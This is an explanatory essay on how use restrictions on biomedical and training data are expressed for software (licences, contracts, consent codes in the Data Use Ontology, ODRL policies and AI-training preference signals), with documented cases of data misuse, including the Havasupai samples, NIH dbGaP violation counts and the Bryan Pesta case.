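# Machine-readable use restrictions for training data and released model weights

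## What a use restriction is, and what a machine can do with one

A use restriction is a condition on what recipients of data or AI models may do with them, such as diabetes research only, no commercial use, no AI training, or no surveillance. An access restriction limits who may obtain the material, and data owners often impose both. For a long time use restrictions existed only as prose, which lawyers and ethics committees interpreted case by case. Several groups now write them for software as well. Geneticists label datasets with short codes for what patients agreed to, web publishers post files that tell crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) what to leave alone, and AI developers release models under licences that forbid particular uses. How much difference this makes depends on where a condition gets its legal force and how much of it a program can evaluate.

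Suppose a hospital shares eye scans on condition that recipients use them only for diabetes research. A company obtains the scans, trains a model on them and posts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a public website. Sharing data under such conditions is already routine. AI-READI, a project with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, studies people with and without type 2 diabetes. UW Medicine's *Flagship AI-ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study* lists eye scans, glucose measurements, survey answers and readings from sensors in participants' homes among its data. According to AIM-AHEAD's *Bridge2AI AI-READI Frequently Asked Questions*, a researcher who wants the data logs in through a verified identity system, agrees to use them only for research related to type 2 diabetes, and accepts a set of licence terms. Bridge2AI's *Flagship Dataset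 of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* counts 539 approved requests. AI-READI (2025) wrote the licence terms with machine learning in mind and allows commercial reuse, so a company could properly receive the data.

### From scans to weights

A dataset is a selected and organised collection of records, here scans with doctors' diagnoses attached. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples in batches, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusts every weight slightly after each batch to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can run. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller and more specific dataset. A stranger who downloads the hospital-trained model could fine-tune it to estimate a person's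 age from the same kind of scan, a task that doesn't involve diabetes.

The file of weights does not normally contain the scans. According to Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026), models pick up facts, general patterns and statistical relationships from the works in a collection, and copyright protects none of these. (Creative Commons is the non-profit behind the most widely used standard licences for sharing creative work.) But models sometimes memorise particular examples closely enough to reproduce them. Creative Commons notes in a primer on AI training that, at present, the only way to find out whether a model has memorised a work is to get it to produce something substantially similar to the original. So the hospital cannot assume that a condition on the scans also applies to the weights.

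### Where a restriction gets its force

The hospital has three legal instruments at its disposal, and they fail in different places.

A copyright licence gives permission to copy, subject to conditions. The advantage of relying on copyright is that it binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the owner, so a stranger who copies without permission infringes. But the conditions matter only to someone who needs the permission, and the laws of many countries let people copy works for certain purposes without asking. The EU's exception for text and data mining is one example. Creative Commons says its own licences "apply only when copyright permission is required".

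Many people who share their work wrongly expect a stricter licence to keep AI developers out. Creative Commons (2025) warns that choosing one for this purpose is not effective and may block uses the author would have welcomed, such as translations. *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (Creative Commons, 2023) points out that the licences give permission only under copyright and leave privacy law untouched, so a developer who follows a licence exactly may still break another law. A copyright licence is therefore a poor place for a hospital to restrict patients' scans to "diabetes research only".

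A contract binds whoever accepts it. It can usually forbid things that copyright law would allow, since the recipient has agreed to give them up. Biomedical repositories restrict use this way. Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2025), in *Toward ethical provenance tracking*, compared 29 agreements under which research institutions release genomic and health data, and found that almost all limited use to the research purposes described in the agreement or its supporting documents. Some also ruled out commercial use, clinical use or use in criminal proceedings.

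A contract does not bind outsiders. All 29 agreements barred the recipient by default from passing the data to third parties. In discussing their own model clause, Bernier and colleagues explain that this is because an outsider has signed nothing, so the institution that released the data would have no recourse against them. The hospital can therefore pursue the company for breach of contract, but not the student who found the weights online. Even its claim against the company depends largely on whether the agreement addresses models. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template, defines "AI Model" to include the associated parameters and weights, while an agreement that mentions only "the data" leaves the two sides to argue over whether it covers weights. The company could put its own conditions on the weights, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects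 weights, and a contract would bind only those who accepted it.

Acceptance can be stronger or weaker. *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model* (Alter, Gonzalez-Beltran and colleagues, 2020) places data repositories' practices on a scale that runs from no agreement, through an anonymous click on an online form, to registration, an investigator's signature and finally the signature of the investigator's institution. Someone who clicks "I agree" anonymously may well be bound by the terms, but the hospital would not know whom to sue if that person broke them.

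Research consent is what participants agreed to when they gave their data. It is the moral origin of most restrictions on medical data, but the researcher at another university who eventually uses the data has never seen the patient or signed the patient's form. Alter and colleagues describe how the terms reach that researcher. Participants sign a consent form that an ethics board has approved. The institution holding the data writes those terms into a data use agreement, which officials at the recipient's institution sign. At dbGaP, the US government's main repository for linked genetic and health data, the applicant's research plan then becomes part of the agreement and limits them to the approved analyses. Consent therefore reaches the eventual user as a contract term, and if it is left out at any step, it is missing for everyone after that step.

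One study can also contain several consents. In an atrial fibrillation study from Massachusetts General Hospital, one group of patients allowed general health and biomedical research, except ancestry research, while another allowed only research on their own condition. The entry for the second group, which Alter and colleagues reproduce, first restricts use to atrial fibrillation "and related disorders" and two sentences later to atrial fibrillation "and cardiovascular disease". A person would probably allow a heart-attack study under the second wording and hesitate under the first, but someone has to choose one wording before a program can apply the restriction.

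Besides these three, there is the preference signal, which binds nobody by itself. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, defines short labels that a publisher can attach to a file or web page. With the label train-ai=n, for example, the publisher asks others not to use the material to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. According to the draft, whoever receives the signal "has a choice whether to follow those preferences". A signal can gain force if a statute or a contract attaches consequences to it, and the vocabulary is meant for use both where that has happened and where it has not.

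Creative Commons proposed a set of signals that would rely on shared norms. According to its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), its community consistently responded that signals do not meaningfully shift power without enforcement. Creative Commons is now refining a legal tool instead, with a first test version due in early 2027, according to its *CC Signals* page.

### Reading, checking and enforcing

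People use "machine-readable" loosely for three properties that are worth keeping apart.

A restriction is *machine-readable* when software can find the condition and identify its terms. A program that processes the label train-ai=n, for example, gives one of three answers (allowed, disallowed or unknown) without having to interpret a sentence. However, under the rules that Keller and Thomson set out, a capital letter in the label makes the whole statement unreadable. If a publisher typed Train-AI=n, the answer would be "unknown", as if they had expressed no preference.

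A restriction is *machine-checkable* when software can decide, from stated or observed facts, whether a given use meets it. In *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025) define such a check for policies written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard vocabulary for permissions, prohibitions and obligations published by the World Wide Web Consortium. They represent the world as a log of events, each with a time, an actor, an action and an object. The log violates a policy if any event matches a prohibition or matches none of the permissions, or if any obligation has no event that fulfils it. This check translates into an ordinary database query.

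In their worked example, Alice prints a picture at time 1, Bob reads a 450-page book at time 2, and Alice prints the book at time 3. The policy permits Alice to print the picture, forbids Bob to read the book between times 3 and 5 if it has more than 250 pages, and obliges Bob to read it before time 3. Bob read it at time 2, so he met his obligation and avoided the forbidden period. The log still violates the policy, because the scheme forbids anything that is not permitted, and no permission covers Bob's reading or Alice's printing of the book. Bob therefore breaks the policy by doing what it obliges him to do. The check applies the rules exactly, so flaws in the rules carry through to the result.

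The same method works before any data is transferred. The recipient's request becomes a second policy, and software checks the two policies for conflicts. Biomedical repositories can make a similar comparison with the Data Use Ontology, a standard hierarchy of consent codes.

A restriction is *machine-enforced* when a failed check prevents the use. ODRL has no mechanism for this, and *Open Digital Rights Enforcement Framework (ODRE)* (Cimmino, Cano-Benito and García-Castro, 2024) adds one. In one example, the software reads the current time from the clock and lets someone read a file only if it is later than 08:00. Another policy fetches the temperature from an online weather service and opens the file only above 35 degrees. Almost any condition can be enforced this way if a computer can look up the relevant fact. Cimmino and colleagues accept that some conditions, such as the more abstract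 ones from privacy law, do not meet that test. "Diabetes research only" looks like one of these, because a computer cannot look up a reader's purpose. Enforcement also stops once the file has been released, so if the reader can keep a copy, the 08:00 rule governs only the first reading.

### Declared facts and observed facts

A check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. Some facts are declared by the recipient, such as the intended purpose. Others are observed, meaning they come from a source other than the recipient, such as a clock or a server log. Software can correctly match a declared purpose to a consent code, but the match does not show what the recipient will do.

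Even with good record-keeping, purpose is hard to establish because an auditor sees only behaviour. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, observed that earlier systems for enforcing purpose rules all assumed that each action came labelled with its purpose, which is what an auditor needs to find out. In their example, a physician sends a patient's record, with an X-ray, to a private practice that the physician owns. The purpose may be diagnosis or profit, and the transmission looks the same either way.

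Tschantz and colleagues proposed treating purpose as a matter of planning. The auditor builds a model of the states the patient's case can be in, the actions open to the physician, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a score for how well the action serves treatment. The auditor then computes the best plans for treatment alone, leaving out any step that adds nothing. If the first X-ray already settled the diagnosis, sending the record on was redundant, and no optimal plan includes it. Nor does any optimal plan include sending the record before the X-ray was in it. In either case, the auditor can conclude that the action was not for treatment. An action that fits some optimal plan might still have had another motive, so this kind of audit can establish some violations but can never certify compliance. It also needs a fairly complete model of the physician's choices,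 which is hard to build in a hospital, and the equivalent is harder to build in a company's research department. A log of the company's training run would show a program reading scans and updating weights, whatever product the company had in mind.

Most systems in use do not keep a log. AI-READI asks users for a promise. For the Nigerian brain-scan collection described in *A labeled Clinical-MRI dataset of Nigerian brains*, a committee evaluates each applicant's stated purpose, and the applicant signs a binding agreement. The committee still has only the applicant's statement to judge. After release, the model agreement that Bernier and colleagues drafted relies on the user to submit a final report and to notify the data holder of any breach, and it limits audits to security paperwork. They have good reasons for this. Inspections cost both sides money, small institutions would struggle with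 them, and a harsh right to terminate could lead researchers to hide breaches rather than report them. But these limits leave the recipient as the main source of evidence about its own compliance.

Even where logs exist, they cover only monitored machines. Salas and colleagues' scheme treats any event missing from the log as if it never happened, so if a hospital's records stop at the download, every later use passes the check.

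### What to ask of a restriction

The answers to four questions show how effective any use restriction is: whether software can decide if a given use complies, whom the restriction binds, who would notice a breach, and what happened when someone noticed one.

The Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, have had to answer all four. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) recounts how the tribal council in 1990 authorised researchers from Arizona State University to look for a genetic link to diabetes, which was widespread among its members. The researchers spoke to members only of diabetes, but the consent forms gave the aim as to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". A program that matched later requests against that wording would have approved the schizophrenia research that followed, though presumably not the studies of inbreeding and ancient migration. The university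 had dealt with the tribe directly, but the DNA also went to researchers elsewhere who had not. Nobody on the tribe's side knew until 2003, when an investigation counted 23 publications from the samples, 15 of them on subjects other than diabetes. The tribe sued for $60 million. In 2010 the university's governing board settled for $700,000, the return of the remaining blood, and a five-year joint programme on education, health and economic development.

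## Consent codes for biomedical data and how requests are matched to them

Study teams word their consent forms differently, and the data access committees that control the resulting datasets must interpret those forms to decide whether a researcher's plan fits the conditions on the data. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili et al., 2021) reports that committees can reach different decisions about broad phrases such as "related conditions", and that their interpretations can shift over time. With consent codes, someone interprets the consent form once, when the data enters a repository, and software can then compare each request with the codes.

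### From dbGaP's categories to one ontology

The codes began at the US repository dbGaP. According to EBISPOT's *DUO*, the public documentation of the current standard, dbGaP drew up a controlled vocabulary in 2011 and 2012 and asked depositors to use it to describe their conditions on data use. The categories included general research use (GRU) and health, medical or biomedical research only (HMB). The vocabulary was poorly suited to software because it did not record that biomedical research is a kind of general research. Depositors also often typed disease names as free text, so a program could not work out that a dataset for cancer research would also cover a lung cancer study.

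In 2016, Stephanie Dyke of McGill University and colleagues published Consent Codes, which extended dbGaP's categories and arranged them in a hierarchy. The Automatable Discovery and Access Matrix (ADA-M), from a team led by Anthony Brookes, followed in 2018. It has finer categories, and researchers can describe their projects with the same categories that repositories use to describe datasets.

In early 2018 the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that sets standards for sharing genomic data, began combining all three into the Data Use Ontology (DUO). An ontology is a vocabulary that also records how its terms relate, in a form software can reason over. The group deliberately kept DUO small. Lawson and colleagues explain that it left out disputed terms unless someone had an immediate use for them. The steering committee approved DUO unanimously in January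 2019. In its announcement, GA4GH listed several systems that already used the codes, including the researcher portal of All of Us, a large US health study.

Published counts of DUO terms differ. Lawson and colleagues give 25 for June 2021. Pandit and Esteves, in *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for health-data sharing*, tabulate five permissions and 18 modifiers, which makes 25 with the two headings above them. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, count the same five permissions but 13 modifiers. The working vocabulary is therefore about 20 codes. Pandit and Esteves' table also includes ten more that describe requests.

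GA4GH's 2021 paper on DUO counts over 200,000 labelled datasets, but its table attributes 203,900 of them to one Japanese biobank network, AMED, which counts each sample as a dataset. The other six custodians with figures had 2,544 in total. Researchers also do not necessarily use the labels. Of those who applied for the Sanger Institute's Cancer Genome Project data between April and October 2020, 2.6% had used the tool that searches for datasets by DUO code.

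### Permissions and modifiers

A typical DUO label combines a permission, the broad kind of research that participants agreed to, with any modifiers that apply. The five permissions are no restrictions, general research (GRU), health or biomedical research (HMB), research on a specific disease (DS), and research on population origins or ancestry (POA). The DS code needs a second code, now taken from a separate ontology called Mondo, to name the disease.

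GRU, HMB and DS run from the broadest permission to the narrowest. Diabetes research is a kind of biomedical research, which is a kind of general research, so a diabetes project can use datasets labelled GRU, HMB or DS for diabetes. A broader project cannot use datasets with a narrower label. In an example from EBISPOT's documentation, a researcher who asks for cancer data will not see datasets labelled for lung cancer only, because a general cancer project might go beyond lung cancer. A researcher who asks for lung cancer data will see datasets labelled for cancer as a whole.

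Ancestry research is a separate branch under general research, so a request to study population origins returns datasets labelled GRU but not those labelled HMB. Data from the atrial fibrillation patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who allowed any health research except ancestry studies would therefore fit HMB without a modifier.

Modifiers add conditions. A committee can check some of them before it releases anything, such as whether the applicant works for a non-profit organisation, has ethics approval or belongs to a named institution. Others are duties for the recipient to carry out after release, such as publishing the results, returning enriched data to the repository, or holding back publication until a certain date. Software can record that the applicant accepts these duties at the time of the request, but someone has to check later whether they carried them out.

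### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital deposits a dataset with the codes HMB and NCU, which stands for non-commercial use. A drug company wants the data for diabetes research. Under the search rules in EBISPOT's documentation, the comparison goes as follows:

1. The company's researcher describes the project in a structured form. The project focuses on a disease, the disease is diabetes, and the purpose is commercial.
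2. The software tests the permission. For diabetes research it accepts datasets labelled GRU or HMB, datasets labelled for diabetes, and datasets labelled for any wider disease category that contains diabetes. This dataset has the code HMB, so the permission passes.
3. The software tests the modifiers. For a commercial request it accepts only datasets with neither NCU nor NPU, the code that excludes for-profit organisations. This dataset has NCU, so the test fails.
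4. Because the request has to pass every test, the result is "not compatible".

A university's request to use the same data for non-commercial diabetes research would match. The company's request would also match if the hospital had left out NCU, because these rules treat a missing modifier as no restriction, even if the depositor forgot to include it. The policy-checking scheme in Salas and colleagues' work does the opposite and treats anything a policy does not permit as a violation.

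These steps compare uses but do not establish the applicant's identity. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (2018) treats identity as a separate check that comes first. Lawson (2020), in *Next Generation Data Access Models*, describes a version in which an official at the researcher's institution vouches for the researcher once, and the researcher can then apply to committees without a new signature each time.

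### Two meanings of "commercial"

Lawson and colleagues found that committees disagree about consent forms that prohibit "commercial use". Some exclude companies altogether, while others admit a company if its project has no commercial purpose. DUO has a code for each interpretation. NPU restricts the type of organisation, NCU restricts the purpose of the work, and another code combines the two restrictions.

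The first two result columns for the four requests below are based on what the codes mean. The last column is based on the documented search rule, which treats commercial organisations and commercial purposes as one question.

| Request for diabetes research | Dataset coded NCU | Dataset coded NPU | Search rule, for either code |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, academic study | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
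| University, developing a test to sell | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Company, study with no commercial purpose | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Company, developing a test to sell | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The search is stricter than the codes in two cases. It hides an NCU dataset from a company with a non-commercial study, and an NPU dataset from a university with a commercial one. This protects participants, but it loses the distinction between the purpose of a study and the type of organisation running it, which a committee would have to apply by hand.

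Separate codes also help little with older consent forms. If a form from 2005 says only "no commercial use", someone has to pick a code, and participants may have had either meaning in mind, or neither. For new studies, GA4GH's Machine-Readable Consent Guidance, approved in 2020, offers consent clauses already matched to DUO codes, so research teams that use it settle the meaning before participants sign.

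### Translating real consents into codes

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to apply the codes. DUOS stores a dataset's conditions and a researcher's request as DUO terms, compares them, and shows the result to the committee. Lawson's 2020 presentation lists three questions for the DUOS trials: whether people can translate official conditions into codes, whether they can do the same for a research proposal, and whether an algorithm can then reach the same decision as a human committee.

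Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, tested all three on selected datasets from the Broad's own repository. They were able to express 118 of 123 data use limitations (96%) and all 52 research proposals in DUO terms.

In a much larger 2023 study, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues took the 2,425 studies registered at dbGaP in October 2021 and mapped the data use limitations for each group of participants to DUO codes by hand. A co-lead of the group that maintains DUO organised the work. On the first pass, 91% of the limitations mapped and about 5% were unclear. Five experts, most of them chairs of committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ruled on the unclear cases, which raised the mapped share to 93% of 3,575 limitations.

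Another 3% mapped in part. One limitation allowed research on "brain health and disease", and Mondo has a code for brain disease but none for brain health. The remaining 112 did not map at all. Of these, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing, smoking or the human microbiome, and 40 named a loose group of disorders, such as craniofacial ones. Another 16 named a condition or trait, such as preterm birth or mammographic density, that the disease ontology did not classify as a disease. Results also varied between institutes, with 98% of the National Cancer Institute's limitations mapping, compared with 87% of the National Human Genome Research Institute's.

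A high score was likely because DUO took its main categories from dbGaP. About 1,400 of the groups were already labelled GRU, 800 HMB and 1,300 disease-specific, so for most of them the exercise only converted a dbGaP category to the DUO category derived from it. The result shows that NIH could move its existing labels to DUO with little loss. The institutions that submitted the data had decided years earlier which labels fit the consent forms, and the exercise did not test those decisions. A harder test would give the original forms to several people and count how often they chose the same codes.

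Some patient groups object to a small vocabulary because it may lack a code for their disease. GA4GH's 2021 paper rejects this objection, arguing that broad codes such as GRU and HMB already let researchers study a rare condition and make a discovery about it more likely. Representatives of RARE-X, a rare disease community, came to agree and now promote DUO. The argument works for patients who mainly want more research on their condition, but not for participants who want to allow research only in an area such as preterm birth, for which the mapping found no suitable code.

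### Comparing the software with a committee

For the third question, Cabili and colleagues found that the algorithm's results matched the committee's manual decisions in every case. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) give the number of requests as 51 in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*. Australian BioCommons, a research infrastructure organisation, reports a lower agreement rate of over 90% from testing.

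The software matched the committee's decision on all 51 requests, which is a good result for a program that applies a few rules, but it is not a general accuracy rate. The sample is so small that, even if the requests had been drawn at random, software that disagreed with the committee nearly 6% of the time would still match it on all 51 about one time in twenty. The requests weren't a random sample, since the datasets were selected from one institute's repository. How much the agreement means also depends on how many requests the committee refused, because a program that approved everything would agree perfectly with a committee that did the same.

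The Broad's committee was also an unusually favourable partner for the test. It had handled requests through DUOS since early 2018, and EBISPOT's documentation describes a trial in which the committee's experts reviewed requests in parallel with the algorithm while the developers used their feedback to improve it. Its agreement with the algorithm is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a committee that had never seen the software. Two NIH committees tested or piloted DUOS in 2019, and four more did so in 2020.

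Finally, the comparison began after people had coded both the conditions and the proposals. Most of the disagreement between committees that Lawson and colleagues describe is about how to interpret words, and the coding step removes it before the algorithm starts. The test supports the claim that software can do the remaining logic once people agree on the codes.

### Why committees have kept the decision

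Cabili and colleagues found that requests for dbGaP data had grown exponentially since 2006, and they considered this growth unsustainable with manual review. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2023) reports a global survey of data access committee members, in which 43% of respondents thought that standard codes such as DUO would shorten processing and the same share thought they would make reviews more consistent. Respondents were more positive about software in general, and 86% named record-keeping and auditing as a benefit.

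In *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024) spoke to 17 committee members from seven countries in 13 interviews in 2022. All of them rejected fully automating decisions on data requests. They doubted that software could judge sensitive requests, which they thought required knowledge of the ethical, legal and cultural setting in which people gave their data. One said their committee includes community members for this reason. Another was unsure how citizens of their country would feel about automatic decisions on data sharing.

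Committee members were much keener to hand over the tedious parts to software. The application forms they shared ran from 3 to 18 pages, and members spent a lot of time checking that applicants had filled them in and attached the right documents. One member of a nine-person committee, made up mostly of directors and professors, thought software could do half the work.

The interview study is small, and many interviewees came from large, well-funded institutions. The team recruited some of them from a GA4GH working group chaired by three of the researchers, one of whom worked at the Broad. If interviewees wanted to please the researchers, they would have been too favorable to automation, so their unanimous refusal is more convincing than their praise for efficiency.

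As Rahimzadeh and colleagues described it in 2022, the DUOS algorithm suggests a decision alongside the committee's own review. Lawson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they plan to automate decisions gradually, starting with GRU datasets. This order is sensible because a wrong match does the least harm where participants agreed to almost any research.

Technical and legal obstacles can keep an institution from using a matching system even when the matching works well. *Data Access Committee Management Systems* (Carnuccio, Cowley and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group of Australian research institutes looked for software to run their committees in 2023. They called the matching algorithm in DUOS sophisticated and the system polished, but their developers could not get a copy running outside the Broad. Using the Broad's own copy would have meant storing information in the United States,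 and some donors' consent might not allow even a description of their data to leave Australia. The standard access agreement also followed US law, and each organisation could have only one committee. The group chose a Finnish system, REMS, which met all but two of their essential requirements.

### Plain-text definitions and the ODRL rewrite

Pandit and Esteves object on more technical grounds that DUO defines each code in an ordinary sentence. The links between DUO terms are machine-readable, so a program can work out that diabetes research falls under biomedical research. But a program can apply NCU only if a programmer has read its definition and written a rule for it, and another programmer may write a different rule.

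They therefore rewrote the codes as formal rules in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). NCU becomes a permission for non-commercial purposes and a prohibition on all others. NPU becomes a rule about the recipient, permitting non-profit organisations and prohibiting for-profit ones. The code that requires publication becomes a duty to distribute the results. Their matching program checks the prohibitions first and refuses the request if any applies. It then checks that the request satisfies every permission.

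Writing the rules out exposed gaps in the definitions. Several DUO codes say that use "is limited to" something, which could simply permit that use or could also prohibit all others. Pandit and Esteves chose the stricter meaning. They also decided that a use is prohibited when one code on a dataset permits it and another prohibits it. DUO's documentation explains how broader and narrower categories work for research purposes but not for places, so they supplied that rule themselves. Under their rule, a researcher who wants to use data across Europe cannot use a dataset restricted to Spain, but a researcher in Spain can use one restricted to Europe. They acknowledge that the result reflects their own interpretation of the codes.

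The 2021 GA4GH paper had already argued against languages of this kind, on the grounds that asking people to translate an intuitive condition into formal logic leads to complexity, confusion and a greater risk of error. The two designs can coexist, though, because Pandit and Esteves attach their rules to the existing codes. Depositors would still choose from a short list, while programs would use those rules. This would help different programs return the same result for the same request, but a depositor who picked the wrong code would still get the wrong rule.

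According to Pandit and Esteves' summary, a newer proposal called Digital Use Conditions lets each policy specify whether conditions it does not mention are permitted or forbidden. DUO leaves this to the software. The default matters most for uses that nobody had in mind when they chose the codes.

### Requests that the codes handle badly

An AI developer might want to train a generative model, such as one that produces artificial eye scans, on a dataset labelled for diabetes research only. DUO has a modifier, NMDS, that bars methods research outside the dataset's other restrictions. EBISPOT's documentation describes methods research as "analytic/software/technology development", but it is unclear whether that covers training a generative model. Training is software development, but a trained model retains patterns from the data and sometimes whole examples, whereas researchers who test a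 new statistical technique on patient data usually keep the technique and discard the data.

The answer depends on how the developer describes the project:

- If the developer calls it methods development, the search rules accept any dataset without NMDS. The diabetes-only dataset passes, whatever disease the model is for.
- If the developer calls it health research, the dataset fails, because health research is broader than diabetes research.
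- If the developer calls it diabetes research, the dataset passes, although the finished model might be useful for many other things.

A developer could give any of these descriptions in good faith, because the rules call for the most specific purpose and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. NIH has since addressed generative models in separate rules. Until a code exists for these models, a committee member has to read such requests.

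The codes also don't account for changes in the law. For example, women in an American study might give their genomes and pregnancy histories for health research, and their state might later make abortion a crime. Records that were harmless when the women signed could then help an investigator. A new request to study miscarriage would still match the HMB code, because the code describes only permitted purposes and doesn't cover danger to participants. DUO's maintainers guarantee that a code's meaning never changes, which helps consistency but also means that a label assigned before the new law produces the same result after it.

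A committee member who follows the news might well stop such a request, or ask for the miscarriage records to be removed first. The hospital could also change the label. But the software would not prompt either of them to do so, and a new label would not reach researchers who already have a copy of the data.

### What a match proves

A match shows that the purpose an applicant declared falls within the codes attached to a dataset, under one version of the ontology and one set of matching rules. Either the declared purpose or the codes can be wrong. In a table of policy incidents, NIH (2018) lists an investigator who accidentally reversed the data use limitations on data submitted to the agency. Even software that worked correctly would have compared every later request with the wrong conditions.

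The software can check only the applicant's description of the intended use. Approved researchers also sign an agreement with NIH to use the data according to participants' consent, and this contract, rather than the match, gives NIH grounds to act if they do something else. A match also does not establish that the use is lawful. According to EBISPOT's documentation, no one has validated DUO as a tool for complying with the EU's data protection law or any other legal framework, and the organisation that releases the data is responsible for compliance.

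A failed match is not conclusive either. The request from the company with a non-commercial diabetes study does not match an NCU dataset in the documented search, although the code allows the project. A committee that treated failed matches as final would reject research that participants had agreed to.

Still, anyone with the codes and the rules can repeat a match, which is an advantage over a committee's judgement. Committees rarely publish their decisions, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues pointed out in 2022, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether two similar applicants were treated the same. With DUOS, an auditor could rerun both requests and see which code caused any difference in the results.

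## What happened when biomedical data were misused after approval

A consent-code match or a committee's approval determines only whether a researcher may have the data. dbGaP is a good place to start looking for evidence of what researchers do afterwards, because NIH has published a list of violations there going back to 2007.

### The official counts

By 1 July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and dealt with 38 violations of its terms, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. That is about 0.1% of approvals. An earlier NIH post, *Genomic Data Sharing*, reported 27 violations in nearly 21,000 approvals, so the rate had changed little.

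*Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, continues the count. NIH told the auditors of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. The report doesn't give the number of approvals for those years, but researchers made about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 alone, and committees approved around 78% of them. Even if the 2023 figure includes renewals that the earlier figure left out, the rate of recorded violations has probably fallen.

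NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes each of the 38 early violations, and about a third were NIH's own mistakes rather than misuse by researchers. For instance, a software bug recorded one refusal as an approval, and committees twice approved requests by accident. In seven cases, about one in 6,000 approvals, researchers did work that their approved request did not cover. In two of those cases, they also broke the conditions on the data.

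GAO's 40 cases include seven more of research outside the approved request and three of research that broke limits on secondary use, such as a ban on for-profit research. Together, the two lists contain about one confirmed case a year of research that participants or NIH had not allowed. Most of the other cases on GAO's list involved compromised servers, data shared with unapproved people, data that still contained identifiers, or papers that failed to cite the NIH database.

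### Wrong labels

Labelling mistakes could affect far more projects than one researcher's misconduct. One investigator sent dbGaP data from 77 participants who had not agreed to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded it before anyone corrected the error. Another dataset included a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 users had copies. NIH mixed up the conditions on two groups of data on three occasions. In two of them, it labelled data restricted to non-profit research as open to general research, but the research that followed happened to fit the correct conditions.

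Matching software could not have caught any of these mistakes, but NIH had a list of everyone who had downloaded each dataset. It could therefore ask all 64 users to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, and it confirmed that they had. This kind of recall works only if everyone who has the data is on the list.

### How breaches came to light

According to GAO, NIH learned of violations when committees noticed problems in approved users' annual renewal requests and final reports, when researchers reported themselves, or when whistleblowers came forward. Users agree to report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it. NIH does not proactively audit whether they meet its minimum security requirements, such as encryption, and reviews an institution's arrangements only after it has reason to suspect an incident. Officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because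 NIH oversees so much genomic research.

These methods work best for breaches that leave a public trace. Five of the 38 early cases concerned embargoes, periods during which only the team that collected the data may publish on it. A paper that breaks an embargo has a publication date on it, and the original team has good reason to look for it. A company that used non-commercial data to improve a product would leave no comparable trace.

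Ten of GAO's 40 cases involved papers that did not cite the NIH database. GAO did not class these as data management or security violations, but the missing citations make misuse harder to report. Outsiders are the most likely source of complaints, and they need a citation to connect a paper to a dataset and ask whether NIH approved the research.

### Bryan Pesta and the Philadelphia data

In August 2019 Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University, and three co-authors published *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*. The paper argued that genetics might partly explain average differences in intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. When a federal appeals court ruled on Pesta's dismissal in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, Judge White (2025) described what had happened.

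The data came from a study of around 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area, which NIH distributes through dbGaP. Pesta had made three requests for it in 2018:

- In April, he proposed to study whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability.
- In July, he proposed to study whether ancestry predicts mental health, as an alternative to the view that biased diagnosis explains why rates of some disorders differ between ethnic groups.
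- In September, he proposed to test how well polygenic scores carry over between ethnic groups. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. He named schizophrenia and educational attainment as the traits, and in one part of the form wrote "educational attainment / intelligence".

Eight days before the September request, Pesta had asked his university for paid leave to study "why are some people (and groups of people) smarter than others". White remarks that Pesta described the research clearly to the university, unlike in his requests to NIH. The university, which was a party to the NIH agreement, had this clear description, while NIH's committee had only the descriptions in his requests.

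Researchers at other institutions raised concerns in September 2019, after reading the paper. NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the data and explain himself, and he replied within days that the September data access request had listed intelligence as a variable. NIH renewed the request that December. It did not rule until May 2021, a month after another outside scientist complained.

NIH found three violations. A companion paper on polygenic scores and intelligence went beyond the mental health request. Pesta had uploaded participants' data to an unapproved online DNA service in the Netherlands to estimate their ancestry. He had also failed to report *Global Ancestry* when he renewed his access. When he appealed, NIH upheld all three findings and cited further violations because a co-author apparently still held the data and refused to destroy it. NIH barred Pesta from its controlled data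 for three years, which the university's provost described as the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher.

Cleveland State held its own investigation, found four instances of research misconduct, and dismissed Pesta in February 2022. He sued, arguing that the university had punished him for his conclusions. He lost in the trial court and again on appeal in November 2025.

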